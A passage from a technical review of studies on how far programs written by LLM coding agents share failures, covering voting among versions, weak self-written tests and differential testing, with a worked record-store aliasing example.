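The gap of about ten percentage points could reflect a modest family effect, but it is weak evidence for one. Each version belongs to many pairs, so the 210 pairs amount to far fewer independent observations. "Same agent" is also only a rough proxy for model family. A pair with one Qwen model (Alibaba) and one Gemma model (Google) counts as the same agent because OpenCode ran both, while a pair with Gemma and Gemini counts as different agents even though both are Google models.

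Changing the programming language didn't prevent identical failures either. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs with a defined correlation, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

### A mistake about circles

Most of the faulty versions went wrong on two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if at least one of certain sets of three points can't fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a similar test with a second radius. To evaluate these conditions correctly, a program must find the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

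The smallest circle enclosing three points is their circumcircle when the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. If one angle is larger, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger. For example, a circle of radius 5 can contain the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't.

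Ron and colleagues print part of a typical example, a Pascal version written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the given circle. These three points pass, since the longest distance between them is 10 and the diameter is 12. The program then calculates the circumcircle and gives the wrong answer. The circumcircle is the familiar circle through three points, so the error fits the explanation that convergence comes from familiar solutions.

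The acceptance test was unlikely to catch this, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests about 92 per cent of the time.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle error is a poor example of that. Whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer, and elsewhere they call the error an implementation mistake. They did find a real ambiguity in conditions 3 and 10, where the specification leaves open whether a program should measure the interior angle or the complementary one. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the limited-precision comparison function can give different results close to a threshold. Versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, and the same function had caused problems for four students in 1986. Clearer wording could resolve the ambiguity about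 angles, but it probably wouldn't stop a model from choosing the wrong circle.

### What the vote removed

To test voting, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did. Single versions failed on an average of 387.44 inputs, and groups on 130.99. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group on 419. Of the groups, 68 per cent never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single versions. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

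The published totals allow an arithmetic reconstruction of where the remaining failures came from, though the researchers do not report it. Suppose 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, 16 of them fail on nothing else, the other two also fail on other inputs, and a separate pair of versions fails on the same ten inputs. The 16 versions form 120 pairs with identical failures, and the separate pair brings the total to 121, which is the sum of the 34 and 87 in the table above. The shared inputs add up to 429, the observed number of coincident failures.

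A group of three fails on all 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18 versions. The number of such groups is:

(153 × 30) + 816 = 5,406

Here, 153 is the number of ways to choose two of the 18, 30 is the number of versions outside the 18, and 816 is the number of ways to choose three of the 18. The mean number of failures across all 17,296 groups is therefore 5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296, or 130.96. The separate pair appears in 46 more groups and adds 0.03, which gives the published figure of 130.99. Subtracting 5,406 and 46 from 17,296 leaves 11,844 groups, the same number that Ron and colleagues found to have no failures.

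The shared defect is almost certainly the circle error. The Rust versions failed only on conditions 9 and 14, and they too had 419 coincident failures. One mistake therefore accounts for nearly all the failures that remained after voting. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, each group would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

Before voting, the shared defect in this experiment contributed an average of 157 failures per version (18 × 419 ÷ 48), so voting reduced its effect by only about a sixth. All other faults together contributed about 230 failures per version, and voting cut that to 0.03. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, since the worst version alone added 218 to the single-version average. Any of the 27 versions that never failed would have done better than the average group of three, but the acceptance test did not distinguish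 them from the rest.

The strongest hint of a family effect comes from Codex, which ran only OpenAI's GPT-5 models. All 11 of its accepted versions ran the million inputs without a failure, while each of the other four agents produced at least one faulty version. If the 18 versions with the shared defect had been distributed at random among the 48, the chance that none of them would be Codex versions is about 1 in 400. However, this pattern was noticed only after the results were known, and it concerns a single task. Each configuration also ran only once, so another run might have given a different result.

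The agents' programs had a mean of 387 failures, well below the students' mean of about 702. This doesn't establish that agents write more reliable programs than people, because later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, as Shape of Code points out. The task is also a limited guide to aliasing. The launch program makes one decision from one set of data, and Ron and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to long-running services that keep state, where a fault like the record store's would do most harm. None of the faults they describe is an aliasing defect.

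### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

A single specification can't show how typical the circle error is. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which covered 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. Each model wrote five programs for each combination of problem, language and prompt style, about 200,000 in total. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences, then discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. This removed 40.8 per cent of the programs. Another 40.2 per cent passed every test, and 19.0 per cent passed the basic tests but failed others.

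Their measure compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected overlap is F₁ × F₂ ÷ T. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. The score is the difference between the actual and expected overlap, in standard deviations. If the two programs fail the same three tests, they score 3.

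The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Failures overlapped significantly more than chance would predict in about 66 per cent of pairs on the ordinary tests and about 72 per cent on the edge cases. But the calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that differences in difficulty are enough to make unrelated programs fail together, so the scores do not measure how much of the overlap comes from shared training.

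The researchers divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. A ratio of 1 would mean that voting achieved all of the expected improvement.

| Make-up of the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model throughout | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language throughout | 0.37 | 0.37 |
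| One prompt style throughout | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Voting delivered less than half of the benefit expected if the versions failed independently, and about a quarter when all the versions came from one model. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages. Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. For each of the 12 models, groups of three versions achieved more of the possible benefit when they included versions from other models.

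The benefit depended a good deal on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible benefit with three versions and 0.69 with five. Pairs of weak models did poorly, and voting among five versions made one such pair worse. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

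These figures compare models, not families. The 12 include two Claude models, several from Qwen and DeepSeek, and both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, so a group with "at least two models" may still come from one developer. The study supports using a different model, but it does not show how much more it helps if that model comes from a different family.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. This seems to contradict the multiple-choice results of Goel and colleagues, in which accurate models made more similar errors. The two studies used different measures, and the range of models may also matter. The weaker models in the contest study shared simple errors that the stronger ones avoided, and the study did not include the largest frontier systems. Models that avoid simple errors can still share others, as the circle error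 shows.

Test results alone can make programs look more diverse than they are, so the researchers also read roughly 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. Some problems had an obvious shared fault. In one, many programs used a slow step-by-step method where a direct formula would do, and all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

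Other problems seemed to produce varied failures. In one, programs had to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Half of the 34 came from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

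The record store could give the same false impression of diversity. The no-copy and shallow versions fail different numbers of probes, but they return the same wrong record on probe 3, so one of each would outvote a correct store on that probe.

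## Why do a model's own tests miss its own mistake?

A builder usually tests its program before reporting that it is done. A faulty record store can pass those tests for three reasons. The builder may have misread the contract, so its expected answers are wrong in the same way as its code. It may have understood the contract but taken the expected answer from the program under test. Or it may have understood the rule but written no test that exercises it. These problems need different remedies, since a fresh reading of the contract can correct a misreading but does not fix a test that takes its expected answer from the faulty program.

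### A misreading shared by the program and its tests

Sion and April (2026) formalize this problem in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. A builder receives a specification S and forms an interpretation of it, Ŝ. It derives both the program P and the tests T from Ŝ, and it stops when P passes T. A pass shows that P and T are consistent, but P is correct only if it satisfies S, and this process never compares P with S directly. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and the tests can agree and both be wrong.

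Suppose a builder takes "independent copy" in the record store's contract to mean a new outer dictionary. It writes the shallow store and then a test of what it thinks should happen to nested lists:

```python
def test_nested_list(store):
    record = fresh()
    store.put("r1", record)
    record["tags"].append("vip")
    assert store.get("r1")["tags"] == ["new", "vip"]
```

The steps are the same as in probe 3, but the expected answer is wrong, so this test passes on the shallow store and fails on the deep-copy store. Writing more tests from the same reading would not help. If somebody later corrected the store, the failing test would look like a reason to undo the correction.

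Another instance of the model might read the contract correctly if it starts with a fresh context. It is less likely to do so if it sees the builder's code, tests or explanations, because it can pick up Ŝ from them. Sion and April add that even separate contexts may leave some of the correlation, because both instances have the same training.

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the system he had built for his own restaurant, in which Claude models had written the payment code. The system sends card payments through a provider called Finix. Each request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets Finix recognise a repeated request and avoid charging the customer twice. If Finix has already received a key, it returns error code 422. The restaurant's system then needs the identifier of the existing payment to find out whether the customer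 has paid.

The code looked for that identifier in one field of the error response. The same repository contained an emulator, a program that imitates Finix for testing. The emulator came from the same author and line of models as the code, and it put the identifier in the field where the code looked for it. Finix's actual response has no such field and gives the identifier only inside a web link and in a message meant for people.

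Dubray found this with one probe of Finix's sandbox, the provider's test service. He created a payment, sent the same key again and fed the captured response to the restaurant's code. The code did not recognise the response as a duplicate and raised a general error. Its recovery procedure for duplicate keys could therefore never run, at least with the version of Finix's interface that the restaurant used.

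Testing against the emulator was still useful. The earlier audit, which combined the emulator with an exhaustive check of a hand-built model, had found seven gaps in how the system handled failures, and Dubray reproduced three of them by running the unmodified code. But no number of emulator runs could have exposed the wrong field. The sandbox response also changed the assessment of one of the seven gaps. The audit had predicted that a duplicate key followed by a failed lookup could lose track of a charge. With the real response, the code never reaches that step and falls back on a slower recovery path that keeps a record of the payment. (The probe did not involve a physical card terminal, and a sandbox can differ from the live service.)

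An aliasing defect could hide in the same way. Suppose a builder writes code that edits records from a caching library, on the assumption that the library returns copies. The builder then tests the code with its own stand-in for the library. The stand-in does return copies, so the tests pass. If the real library returns its own stored objects, the edits will corrupt the cache in production.

### An expected answer taken from the program

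A builder can read the contract correctly and still write a test that cannot detect the fault:

```python
def test_put_is_isolated(store):
    record = fresh()
    store.put("r1", record)
    expected = store.get("r1")
    record["tags"].append("vip")
    assert store.get("r1") == expected
```

This test is meant to check that later edits leave the stored record unchanged, but it passes on all three stores, including the two faulty ones. In those two, `expected` shares its `tags` list with the stored record, so the append changes both and they still match. Running the test with thousands of random records would make no difference, because `expected` would still share its list with the stored record each time.

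In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) calls a test's expectation "state-anchored" if it depends on values produced by the code under test, and "specification-anchored" if it depends only on values from outside that code, such as constants and published procedures. Canedo measured the difference in a working air traffic control simulator.

One of the simulator's tests concerned holding patterns, in which an aircraft flies a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point. The width of the loop is twice the aircraft's turn radius. The test required the measured width to be within 6 per cent of the expected width, but it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function and the aircraft's actual speed. Suppose a fault makes the aircraft fly at 200 knots when it should fly at 230. In this case the radius depends on the square of the speed, so the loop shrinks to (200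 ÷ 230)², or about 76 per cent, of its proper width. The test should fail by a wide margin. However, the expected width shrinks by the same factor, so it passes. If m is the measured value, e is the expected value and the fault multiplies both by k, then:

km ÷ ke = m ÷ e

To measure the effect, Canedo used mutation testing on the module that calculates holding patterns. The existing property tests, which check general rules over many generated inputs, caught 12 of 46 small deliberate changes. Canedo then based the expected values on published speeds and turning rules. The tests caught 21 of the same 46 changes, with no new assertions or changes to the simulator. Eight of the nine extra detections came from replacing the aircraft's actual speed with the published speed for its altitude.

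The practical gain was smaller than it sounds. The same three tests caught all eight changes, which Canedo describes as one symptom counted eight ways. The project's hand-written tests had already caught all but one of the nine.

Canedo also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a healthy set of tests for a four-second timer. These tests calculated the elapsed time from their own inputs and caught 18 of 19 changes. When Canedo edited them to read the elapsed time from the program instead, they caught only 14. A reviewer might well have approved that edit, since it removes what looks like duplicated work.

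State anchoring doesn't always make a test miss a fault. Canedo found six instances in three of the simulator's 12 property suites, and two of those instances accounted for 11 of the 12 detections that the repairs recovered. An anchored test misses a fault when the fault changes the expected value along with the measured one. In the record-store test above, changing one line to `expected = copy.deepcopy(store.get("r1"))` would make the test fail on both faulty stores, because the append would no longer change the expected value. That value would still come from the store, so the test would miss a different fault, such as a `put` that silently drops a field.

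Where an expected value comes from matters more than whether the test computes it. Some testing guides say that an expected value should be a constant, but Canedo points out that this rule would reject the holding-pattern repair, which computes the width in the test from published values. The probes' `fresh()` function also computes its answer while the test runs, but the store cannot alter that answer.

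All of these measurements come from one simulator, which one author wrote with a language model. For the holding-pattern module, sessions with the same model produced the code and both sets of tests. The case is therefore relevant to self-checks, but it does not show that a different author would have avoided the mistake.

### A rule that no test exercises

A builder can also write the deep-copy store correctly but test it only with round trips. The expected answers are all correct, but no test checks that stored records are independent. If another agent later replaces `deepcopy` with `copy` to make the store faster, every test will still pass.

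Sion and April call this "incomplete self-evidence", and it was the only kind of failure they observed in their experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each service had ten written requirements, and the model wrote five versions of each service, along with its own tests. All 15 programs passed a hidden test suite, so there was no sign that the model had misread a requirement or tailored its programs to the tests it could see.

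The programs had no known faults, so the researchers assessed the tests on 46 faults inserted into reference versions of the services. They compared the builder's tests with tests written by a fresh instance of the same model.

| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Inserted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| Fresh instance | Specification only | 90.6% |
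| Fresh instance | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| Fresh instance | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |

The builder and the fresh instance in the last row caught 34 of the 46 faults equally often. The fresh instance caught 11 of the remaining 12 more often, and the builder caught the other one more often. That imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests). The two did not differ on the equipment-loan service.

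The builder's tests typically missed interactions that it had implemented correctly. In the documents service, idempotency keys and pagination cursors (markers for a user's place in a long list) had to belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder's programs followed this rule every time, but across five runs its tests never caught the two inserted faults that broke it. The fresh instance caught them in six of the ten cases. As with independence between stored records, a violation appears only after a test carries out several operations in the right order.

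The fresh context may be only part of the explanation. The fresh instance in the last row used about 126,000 extra tokens per service. After reading the code, it also received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch and could write more tests in response, which the builder could not do. The specification-only result is better evidence for the effect of a fresh context, because that instance never saw the code or the altered versions. A flaw in the researchers' test runner discarded some valid tests from the fresh instances, so their scores are, if anything, slightly low.

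The instance that read only the specification also raised useful questions. The researchers deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty idempotency key was valid. It raised that question in three of five runs, and the builder never did. For the record store, the equivalent question would be whether a copy's nested lists must also be independent.

Canedo's simulator had more serious omissions. When two aircraft are on course to collide, a collision-avoidance system should tell one to climb and the other to descend. The simulator's code chose opposite instructions, but no test checked which instructions the aircraft received. When Canedo wrote that test, the deployed program failed it. A later step in the code changed the instruction to "climb" for any aircraft on final approach, so two aircraft on final approach were both told to climb. The program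 logged the instructions before this step, so every pair looked correct in the 147 recorded activations.

Testing which aircraft should climb required a published rule, because the simulator's own logic could not serve as the standard. The guidance favours instructions that keep the two aircraft from crossing each other's altitude. When its two options tied, the simulator instead told the lower aircraft to climb through the higher one's altitude. Ties were common, so this was its usual behaviour. The correction reversed the instructions in every tied encounter, yet the existing suite of 3,824 tests passed before and after. The code was wrong about the rule and no test checked it, so a misreading and a missing test can occur together.

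Coding agents sometimes write tests that check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 sets of changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) by five coding agents. They found that 80.2 per cent had no recognisable assertion or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists.

That percentage probably makes the tests look worse than they were, because an existing file that received a small change may already have contained good assertions. Newly created files are a fairer measure, and the share of them with stronger checks, such as comparing a result with an expected value, ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. The data cover December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better.

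The classification is also a poor indicator of whether a test would catch an aliasing defect, because it matches patterns in the text of the tests. Probe 1 would count as strong because it compares two values, even though it passes on every version of the store. A test like the one that exposed the jsoup bug could count as weak if its only assertion was that a method returned false.

### Giving the tester the missing rule

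If a self-check fails because the tester lacks information, supplying that information should help even when the same model writes the code and the tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested this with small Python functions. The model that wrote each function received a short description that left out some edge cases, such as what to do with invalid input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests and tried to repair any program that failed them. A program counted as correct if it passed a hand-written test suite that no model had seen.

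Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for the eight main tasks, and 30 of the programs had bugs. The researchers kept the tester the same and changed what it received.

| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 of 30 |
| Description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Description, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 of 30 |
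| Description, with a reminder to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Description and the full rules in a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Description and a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

The content of the rules mattered much more than the number of tests or how the tester organised them. After one round of repair, every program was correct when the tester had the list of rules, compared with 60 per cent when it had only the reminder about edge cases.

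Sonnet also tested its own code. It caught 7 of its 15 buggy programs with the reminder and all 15 with the rules. In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote, tested and repaired their own programs. With the rules, GPT-5.3-codex caught all 18 of its buggy programs, up from 16, and Gemini caught all 24 of its own, up from 20. A model can therefore be a good tester of its own code, or of code from its family, when it is given the rule that the code breaks.

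How much the rules help is less certain, because it depends a good deal on the tester and the set-up. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test-writing for the 30 buggy programs through a different service, Sonnet caught all of them with only the reminder. Claude Opus 4.8 caught half without the rules and all with them.

In another experiment, models reimplemented eight functions from Python's standard library under neutral names and from incomplete descriptions, producing 15 buggy programs and 17 correct ones. The real library functions, which the researchers had not written, served as the oracle. The researchers judged each program with two sets of tests.

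| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The library's documented rules | 100% | 0% |
| A reminder to test edge cases | 83% | 68% |
| An instruction to maximise coverage | 37% | 0% |

Without the rules, the tester had to guess details such as how a function should treat a backslash, and it often guessed wrong. The figures work out to 48 alarms, of which only 25 were for programs with real bugs. The 83 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because tests with wrong expected answers will reject many buggy programs by accident. Tests written when the tester was asked for coverage avoided false alarms but missed most of the bugs.

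A tester that lacked the rules did worse when it could see the program. Given only the reminder, it caught seven of 24 buggy programs without seeing the code and none when it could see it. It had taken the faulty behaviour as intended, which is another way for an expected answer to come from the program. With the rules, it caught all 24 whether or not it could see the code. Sion and April's fresh instances did well after reading code, but that code was correct.

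Haeri and Ghelichi's result applies to missing requirements, and the rules gave the tester information the coding model did not have. On 24 well-specified problems from HumanEval+, a public coding benchmark, rules taken from the problem descriptions did not help. Testers caught 13 of 22 buggy programs with the rules and 14 without them. Most of the bugs were logic errors.

A tester can also have the right rule but choose an input that doesn't expose the bug. One function had to split a list into chunks and reject any chunk size below 1. The tester tried a size of 0, which already caused an error, and missed the fault that appeared with −1. Similarly, a tester who knows that the record store must return an independent copy could change the `name` field and never touch the nested list. A more specific rule, that appending to a nested list after `put` must not change the stored record, leads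 almost directly to probe 3.

Somebody still has to supply that rule. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet to derive the rules from the incomplete descriptions, tests based on them caught only 47 per cent of the buggy programs, fewer than the same tester caught in that set-up without rules. The derived rules mostly restated the normal behaviour. A prompt that stressed errors and boundaries raised the figure to 100 per cent, but the tests then rejected 33 per cent of correct programs because Sonnet had invented some of the rules. A model that treats a shallow copy as fully independent is unlikely to write the rule about nested lists, however carefully it tests the rules it does write.

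## Can comparing the programs reveal an error they share?

A tester who doesn't know the rule about nested lists can still use differential testing, which requires no expected answers. The tester runs two programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference in behaviour. If both programs are deterministic and the specification allows only one answer, a difference proves that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either is correct, since both may be wrong in the same way.

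Programs written separately can fail on the same inputs, as the 1986 experiment and its repetition showed. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) nevertheless treats each program a model writes for a specification as an independent attempt, and treats agreement between programs as a sign that they are likely to be correct.

### The record store compared in pairs

Suppose a tester runs the four probes on two stores and compares the records that `get` returns at the end, without checking either against the contract.

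| Stores compared | Probes on which they differ | Probes on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and shallow | none | 3 and 4 |
| No copy and shallow | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| No copy and deep | 2, 3 and 4 | none |
| Shallow and deep | 3 and 4 | none |

Two shallow stores agree on all four probes. A no-copy store and a shallow one differ on probe 2, where the no-copy store returns "Grace" and the shallow store returns "Ada". A developer who checks the contract will find that "Ada" is correct, and may repair the no-copy store by adding `.copy()`. The two stores will then agree on all four probes but still be wrong on two of them.

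Comparison also depends on the choice of inputs. Every pair in the table agrees when tested only on round trips. Someone still has to think of appending to the nested list, though they no longer need to know the correct result.

Programs can differ without either being wrong, because some specifications allow several answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a contest problem in which a program must replace question marks with letters so that the letters of a given word appear in order within the string. For the string "??" and the word "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. Similarly, suppose one version of the record store makes deep copies and another saves each record as JSON text and rebuilds it on every `get`. If a record's home and billing addresses share one dictionary, the JSON version separates them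 and the deep copy does not. Editing one address then gives different results, and the contract does not settle which is right.

Even when two programs differ because of a real fault, comparing them doesn't show which one contains it unless one is a trusted reference. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) had such a reference in *Beyond Leaderboards*. They checked 216 pieces of migrated database code against the original Oracle database (a commercial product) and could show that 108 were correct.

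### A lower bound on error

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) bases a measurement on differential testing. It defines a model's incoherence on a task, I, as the probability that two programs the model writes separately give different outputs on a random input. The model's error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. Estimating I requires only the model's own programs, without the correct program needed to estimate E.

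The two quantities are related because two programs can differ only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The probability of that is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities of being wrong, and each of those is E. So:

I ≤ E + E = 2E, and therefore E ≥ I ÷ 2

If two programs differ on 20 per cent of inputs, the model's error is at least 10 per cent. Their disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error, because a model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of zero, however often its programs fail.

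In the record store example, a low rate of disagreement can be misleading. If a model writes the shallow store with probability q and the deep store otherwise, its error rate on probe 3 is q, and two of its stores differ with probability 2q(1 − q).

| True error on probe 3 | Chance that two stores differ | Lower bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
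| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who measures 18 per cent can't tell whether a tenth of the stores are faulty or nine-tenths. The bound is nearly exact in the first case and almost useless in the second. Writing more programs helps a good deal when a few of them are right, but no number is enough when the error is 100 per cent. At an error of 90 per cent, ten stores will all be shallow about 35 per cent of the time, and 50 stores only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

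### What the comparison missed

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models and two sets of short Python tasks, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs for each task by altering the benchmark's examples, and used its reference programs to find the true error.

Comparing the programs revealed a difference in 69 per cent of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors, and in 66 per cent of such HumanEval tasks. These figures are shares of tasks, although the paper's summary describes them as shares of incorrect programs. Where no difference appeared, the average error was still 19 per cent on MBPP and 5 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 30 and 11 per cent over all tasks. Some of this error may not be real, since the researchers acknowledge that a task description can be ambiguous or a reference program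 wrong.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the HumanEval results:

| Model | Error on all tasks | Tasks with errors where a difference appeared | Error where no difference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

Agreement among Claude 4 Opus's programs was almost no evidence that they were correct, because they were wrong about as often when they agreed as when they didn't. Llama made more than three times as many errors overall, but its mistakes varied more, so its programs were more trustworthy than Claude's when they agreed. The same reversal occurred on MBPP (15 per cent against 21). DeepSeek's result shows that an accurate model's errors need not be so uniform. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier,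 so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

Generating more programs, or more varied ones, helped more than adding inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, going from two programs to ten raised the detection rate from 40 to 72 per cent, and 50 programs raised it to 81 per cent. Making the model's output more random, while keeping to ten programs, raised the rate from 54 to 81 per cent. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 added only about six percentage points.

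The study does not classify the errors that the comparison missed, so it can't show how many involved copying. Its definition of error also covers only a function's output, so it would overlook some aliasing defects. For example, a function that returns the right value but alters its caller's list would count as correct.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also measure how severely the programs' behaviours differ. They report that this measure predicts correctness better than earlier ones based on sampled programs. But the distance between two shallow stores is zero, so it does not help find a mistake that every program shares.

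### Looking for programs that fail differently

A natural remedy is to compare programs from different models. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, had two small models each write six programs per problem for easy problems from LiveCodeBench. Among the problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, five or six programs shared one wrong behaviour in 31 per cent of cases for GLM4-9B and 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B. In one example, three Qwen programs worked through a list backwards in different ways, but all left the last element out of their count.

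When the researchers took three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6 per cent. Any group of five had to include programs from both models, so the result suggests that the two models rarely made the same mistake. Both models are much weaker than the agents that repeated the 1986 experiment, whose failures often coincided exactly.

Dai and colleagues try to make the errors differ by changing the task. They have a model solve both the original problem and a related one that needs a different algorithm, then check that the two solutions are consistent. For example, a program that reads a file format should recover the data that another program wrote in it. A mistake in one program is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the other. With three models, including GPT-4o, the method raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16 per cent over methods such as generated tests.

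The method can also find correct programs that are rare. On the question-mark problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7 per cent of the time, while its most common wrong behaviour appeared 23 per cent of the time. The method still picked out the correct program, although a vote would favour the error.

A simpler version of this idea might work for the record store. If the specification for the second store required it to keep every record as text, the builder could not store a reference to the caller's list. That store would differ from a shallow one on probes 3 and 4, even if the same model wrote both. The three prompt styles in the contest study by Nogueira and colleagues made little difference, but a requirement to store text rules out this mistake. However, someone would need to have some suspicion that shared references might be the problem to choose that requirement.

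### Agreement proved for every input

The strongest evidence for relying on agreement comes from hardware. In *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four models each wrote five digital circuit designs per task from an English description. The models, each from a different family, were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A formal tool then tried to prove that pairs of designs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. *NoTB* grouped the designs that were proved equivalent and counted the model families in the largest group for each task.

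The evaluation used 70 of 78 tasks and excluded the other eight, mostly because designs or tests would not run. For each remaining task, the benchmark's official tests determined whether the largest group was correct. The method accepts a task's designs if enough families agree. Precision is the share of accepted tasks whose designs are correct, and coverage is the share of the 70 tasks that the method accepts.

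| Families that must agree | Tasks accepted | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 | 94.7% | 27% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% | 33% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% | 49% |
| No requirement | 70 | 44 | 63% | 100% |

The largest group was therefore correct much more often when all four families agreed than when no agreement between families was required (63 per cent). But requiring all four to agree accepted only 18 of the 44 tasks whose largest group was correct. The sample is also small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for precision with all four families is 75 to 99 per cent. By subtraction, only two of the four tasks with exactly three families in agreement were correct, compared with nine of the 11 with exactly two, so precision did not rise steadily with each extra family.

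Alvanaki and colleagues do not describe the one wrong acceptance. The tool proved equivalence over all inputs, so weak comparison tests can't explain it. The four families may have misread the description in the same way, or the description or official tests may have been faulty. The wrong acceptance disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen's designs and required the other three families to agree. The wrong group may have been the largest only because Qwen had contributed several designs to it.

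The proof made a large difference. When the researchers instead grouped the same designs by their behaviour on model-written tests, the precision of four-family agreement was 84 per cent with tests from Gemini or GPT-OSS and only 43 per cent with tests from Claude. For one task, an encoder, Claude's tests grouped four faulty designs with 16 correct ones because no test exercised the difference.

No general method can decide whether two ordinary programs are equivalent, as Wei and colleagues note, so software comparisons usually have to rely on tests. Even a perfect equivalence checker would not expose a shared aliasing defect. If models from four families all wrote the shallow store, it would correctly report that the four programs were equivalent.

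### Unanimous and wrong

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) defines the shared-error floor as the share of problems on which every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. Comparing the models' answers cannot detect these errors. Most of the study concerns reasoning questions, so its figures do not measure coding errors. The main panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, and each model answered every question separately.

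The four models on the panel agreed on only about 26 of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to the answer key, they were wrong on six of those, which is 3 per cent of all the questions but nearly a quarter of the ones they agreed on.

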